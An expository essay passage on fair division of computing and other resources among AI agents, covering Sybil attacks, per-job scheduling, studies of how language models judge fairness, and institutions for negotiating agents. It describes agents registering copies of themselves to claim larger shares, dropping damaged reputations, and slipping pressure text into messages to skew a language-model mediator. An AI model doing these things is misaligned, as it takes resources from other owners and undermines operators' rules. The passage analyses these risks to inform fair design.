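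Under a truthful rule, a system can't gain by lying about its needs, but it can still gain by posing as several systems. If system A registers twice under the dominant-share rule, each copy gets a share as large as system B's.

| Identities A registers | Tasks A can run | Tasks B can run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.15 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 4.26 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 4.43 | 0.30 |

If A registers just two identities, B is worse off than it would be with half of everything. B could also register twice, restoring the split of three tasks and two, but then each would have a reason to add a third identity. The system that can create more identities, or create them faster, has the advantage.

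Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*. People can do it with false names, but software makes it much easier, and each of A's copies can do real work. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes the resulting advantage as structural, because it can arise even when every part of a system works correctly. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) proves that when a good such as a cake is divided among parties who value its parts differently, no rule immune to fake identities is efficient.

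Large markets are normally hard to manipulate because each trader is too small to affect prices. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, studied one such market and found that this protection fails if one owner controls a lasting share of the identities. Nag's first defence is to make identities costly. In the cluster example, a second identity is worth 1.15 tasks to A, so a fee worth 1.2 tasks would deter it. But unless the operator can tell a first identity from a second, B must pay the fee too, losing more than half the value of its two tasks.

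The operator could instead look for copies by their similarity. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) tested this on payments to data providers. Comparing the data didn't stop a provider from gaining by splitting its data between several names. At one setting, splitting multiplied the provider's payment by 1.84, compared with 1.60 with no defence, because the detector had wrongly grouped honest providers together. AI agents might be even harder to sort this way, since two unrelated companies may well use the same model.

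A more promising approach is to count jobs instead of agents. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a fair share of common hardware as an equal share for each job, which the job must divide among any helper agents it creates. Suppose eight machines serve two jobs, one with 12 agents and the other with four. Equal shares per agent would give the first job six machines and the second two. Equal shares per job would give them four each, and neither could get more machines by creating more helpers.

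Lee and colleagues built a scheduler that gives priority to agents that have fallen behind their fair share. For the worst-delayed agents, it cut the delay beyond what a fair share would have caused by an average of 44%, while the hardware completed 92–127% as much work as under the best existing systems. The tests used recorded workloads, so agents had no chance to exploit the new rules. In real use, an owner could try to do so by splitting one job into two.

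The scheduler also avoids relying on what agents say they need, by comparing how long completed work took with an estimate of how long it would have taken on an otherwise idle machine. But this doesn't show whether an agent needed the computing time it used. A language model can nearly always find a use for more, for example by checking its answer again, and an operator would struggle to tell useful checking from a pointless loop.

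### Who is owed a fair share?

Dividing resources by job or owner instead of by agent stops some cheating, but also changes who benefits. Suppose two owners share 100 units. Owner A runs three agents and serves 10 people, while owner B runs one agent and serves 90.

| What the operator equalises | Units for A's owner | Units for B's owner | Units per person (A's side, B's side) |
|---|---|---|---|
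| Shares per agent | 75 | 25 | 7.5, 0.28 |
| Shares per owner | 50 | 50 | 5, 0.56 |
| Shares per person served | 10 | 90 | 1, 1 |

Nag proves a version of this for the market, which can be free of justified envy between identities but still be unfair between the owners behind them.

Today's agents use computing time for their owners' tasks, so it is hard to see what an agent itself loses when its share is small. The better claim seems to belong to the owner or the people the owner serves. That could change if future systems had interests of their own. Each extra copy of a system might then have its own claim, and giving all the copies a single share could be unfair to them. But if each copy got a full share, any system could outvote the others and claim more resources by copying itself.

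Counting people also has problems, because owners can exaggerate how many people they serve, two owners may serve the same person, and a hospital patient may need more than someone playing a game. Another option is to weight shares by what each owner contributed. Parkes and colleagues showed that the dominant-share rule keeps its main properties when weighted this way. Weighting by contribution seems reasonable for a cluster that several companies bought together, but less so for electricity in a shortage, where it would favour owners who were already rich.

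### Do language models choose fair divisions?

An operator might ask a language model to divide the resource fairly instead of choosing a formula, but the model would still have to choose between standards of fairness. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with two people and three items. The first person values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

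| First person gets | Second person gets | Their values | Reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45, 40 | Nobody is envious |
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35, 35 | Both get the same value |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | The worse-off person gets the most |
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80, 40 | The total is highest |

On similar problems, people often preferred divisions that gave each recipient equal value. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely chose such divisions unless they were also envy-free. But when GPT-4o and Claude were given a menu of divisions, they consistently chose the equal one. Part of the difference between people and models may therefore come from the models failing to find an equal division rather than from a weaker preference for equal divisions.

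Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested models on tens of thousands of randomly generated problems and found that those asked to be fair mostly favoured a high total value. They scored each division on how close it came to a relaxed form of envy-freeness, in which removing one item from an envied share would end the envy. GPT-4o averaged 35% on this measure and 92% of the highest possible total value. A standard algorithm that, like the Nash solution, maximises the product of everyone's values scored 100% and 86%. GPT-4o and Gemini did better when the researchers stated the criterion in purely mathematical terms, without the word "fair". That word seems to have brought in the models' own ideas of fairness.

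The recipients in these problems differed in taste but not in ability. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks to 12 smaller models of very different ability, and treated each task as a benefit to whoever received it. Most of the 20 models heavily favoured the productive recipients. When the researchers multiplied equality by efficiency to score the results, assigning tasks at random scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. A simple rule that always chose the recipient with the fewest tasks scored higher than all of them.

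The highest-rated chat models tended to give more weight to the recipients' initial ratings than to their results. That would favour a system with a good reputation over one that had improved. However, the allocators had access to only the last three turns, so they had little other evidence.

Those allocators are all old, but newer models don't necessarily judge fairness more like people do. *Fair Like Us?* compared models' judgements with those of 150 people on the same cases. The models gave the same answer as the matching person 55–67% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest, scored 61%, less than the much smaller Phi-4. People disagree with each other, so no model could have scored 100%.

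The models took more than 80% of the available swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half. But most models never gave up value to help someone else, whereas a substantial fraction of people did. Perfectly fair divisions of whole items often don't exist, so a model that insists on one could hurt its owner by refusing a deal the owner would happily have accepted.

For now, an operator would probably do better to let people choose the standard and have an ordinary program apply it. A language model could still help by turning what each owner says into numbers the program can use.

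### Institutions for agents that negotiate

An operator can impose a rule only on systems it controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an organisation that runs all the agents can control them by itself, while organisations that share a platform must agree on rules. The open internet has no central authority. Institutions between agents could partly make up for this, but a stronger system might find a way to gain an advantage in each of them.

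A mediator can propose a deal for both sides to accept or reject. The one Erdogan and colleagues tested came close to the highest total gain when it had full information. In practice, a mediator would have to rely on what the parties told it, and the better negotiator may also be better at making its case. Language-model mediators may also be open to pressure. In the task-allocation experiment, adding threats or promised rewards to the allocator's instructions made its choices more equal. A party that slipped similar text into its messages might be able to make a mediator's proposals less equal.

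Extraction limits have some of the best experimental support, since SovSim's shared stock lasted longer when the strongest agent couldn't take everything. But if the limit is per agent, an agent can get more by registering copies of itself. If four agents can sustainably take 15 units each and A registers as two, the total rises from 60 to 75 and the stock starts to shrink. The operator could lower the limit to 12 to bring the total back to 60, but A would then get 24 units and the others would each lose three.

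Reputation works only if a bad one is hard to discard. Agents can respond to bad behaviour, as some Claude models did in *Trust Between AI Agents*. But a system that can easily create new identities can drop a damaged one or have its copies vouch for each other. A strong system may not need to hide its bad reputation if its partners have no one else to deal with.

Identity checks would support both limits and reputations by linking each agent to a responsible owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists standards for agent identity as a gap that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill. Even with perfect checks, a large company could set up subsidiaries, each with its own verified agent.

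#### The rules a human negotiator would follow

*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. The company reportedly wants to know how lawyers push for their clients while respecting a reasonable outcome. It is considering how often an agent should check in with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". One idea is for users to sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

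A signed document would make it clearer who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. B could also use a bargaining tactic Schelling described and show A that the document forbids B to accept a lower share. Norms for such documents might therefore need to cover what agents may show each other.

In Project Swap, Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its results by six times as much. This suggests that a ban on ruthlessness would leave most of the stronger agent's advantage in place, at least among colleagues swapping books.

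Anthropic's researchers also compare agents with human brokers. American stockbrokers must look for the best available price, and many brokers and advisers have to pass a licensing exam. Agents might need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their client. This could protect people who don't notice when they get a bad deal, which seems to have happened in Project Deal. But a certificate only sets a minimum standard, so two agents that pass can still be very unequal.

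Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who helped run the tournament of AI negotiators, thinks the effect depends on who gets the best agents. These agents could give skilled representation to people who could never afford it, or widen the gap if they go mainly to those who already have the most resources.
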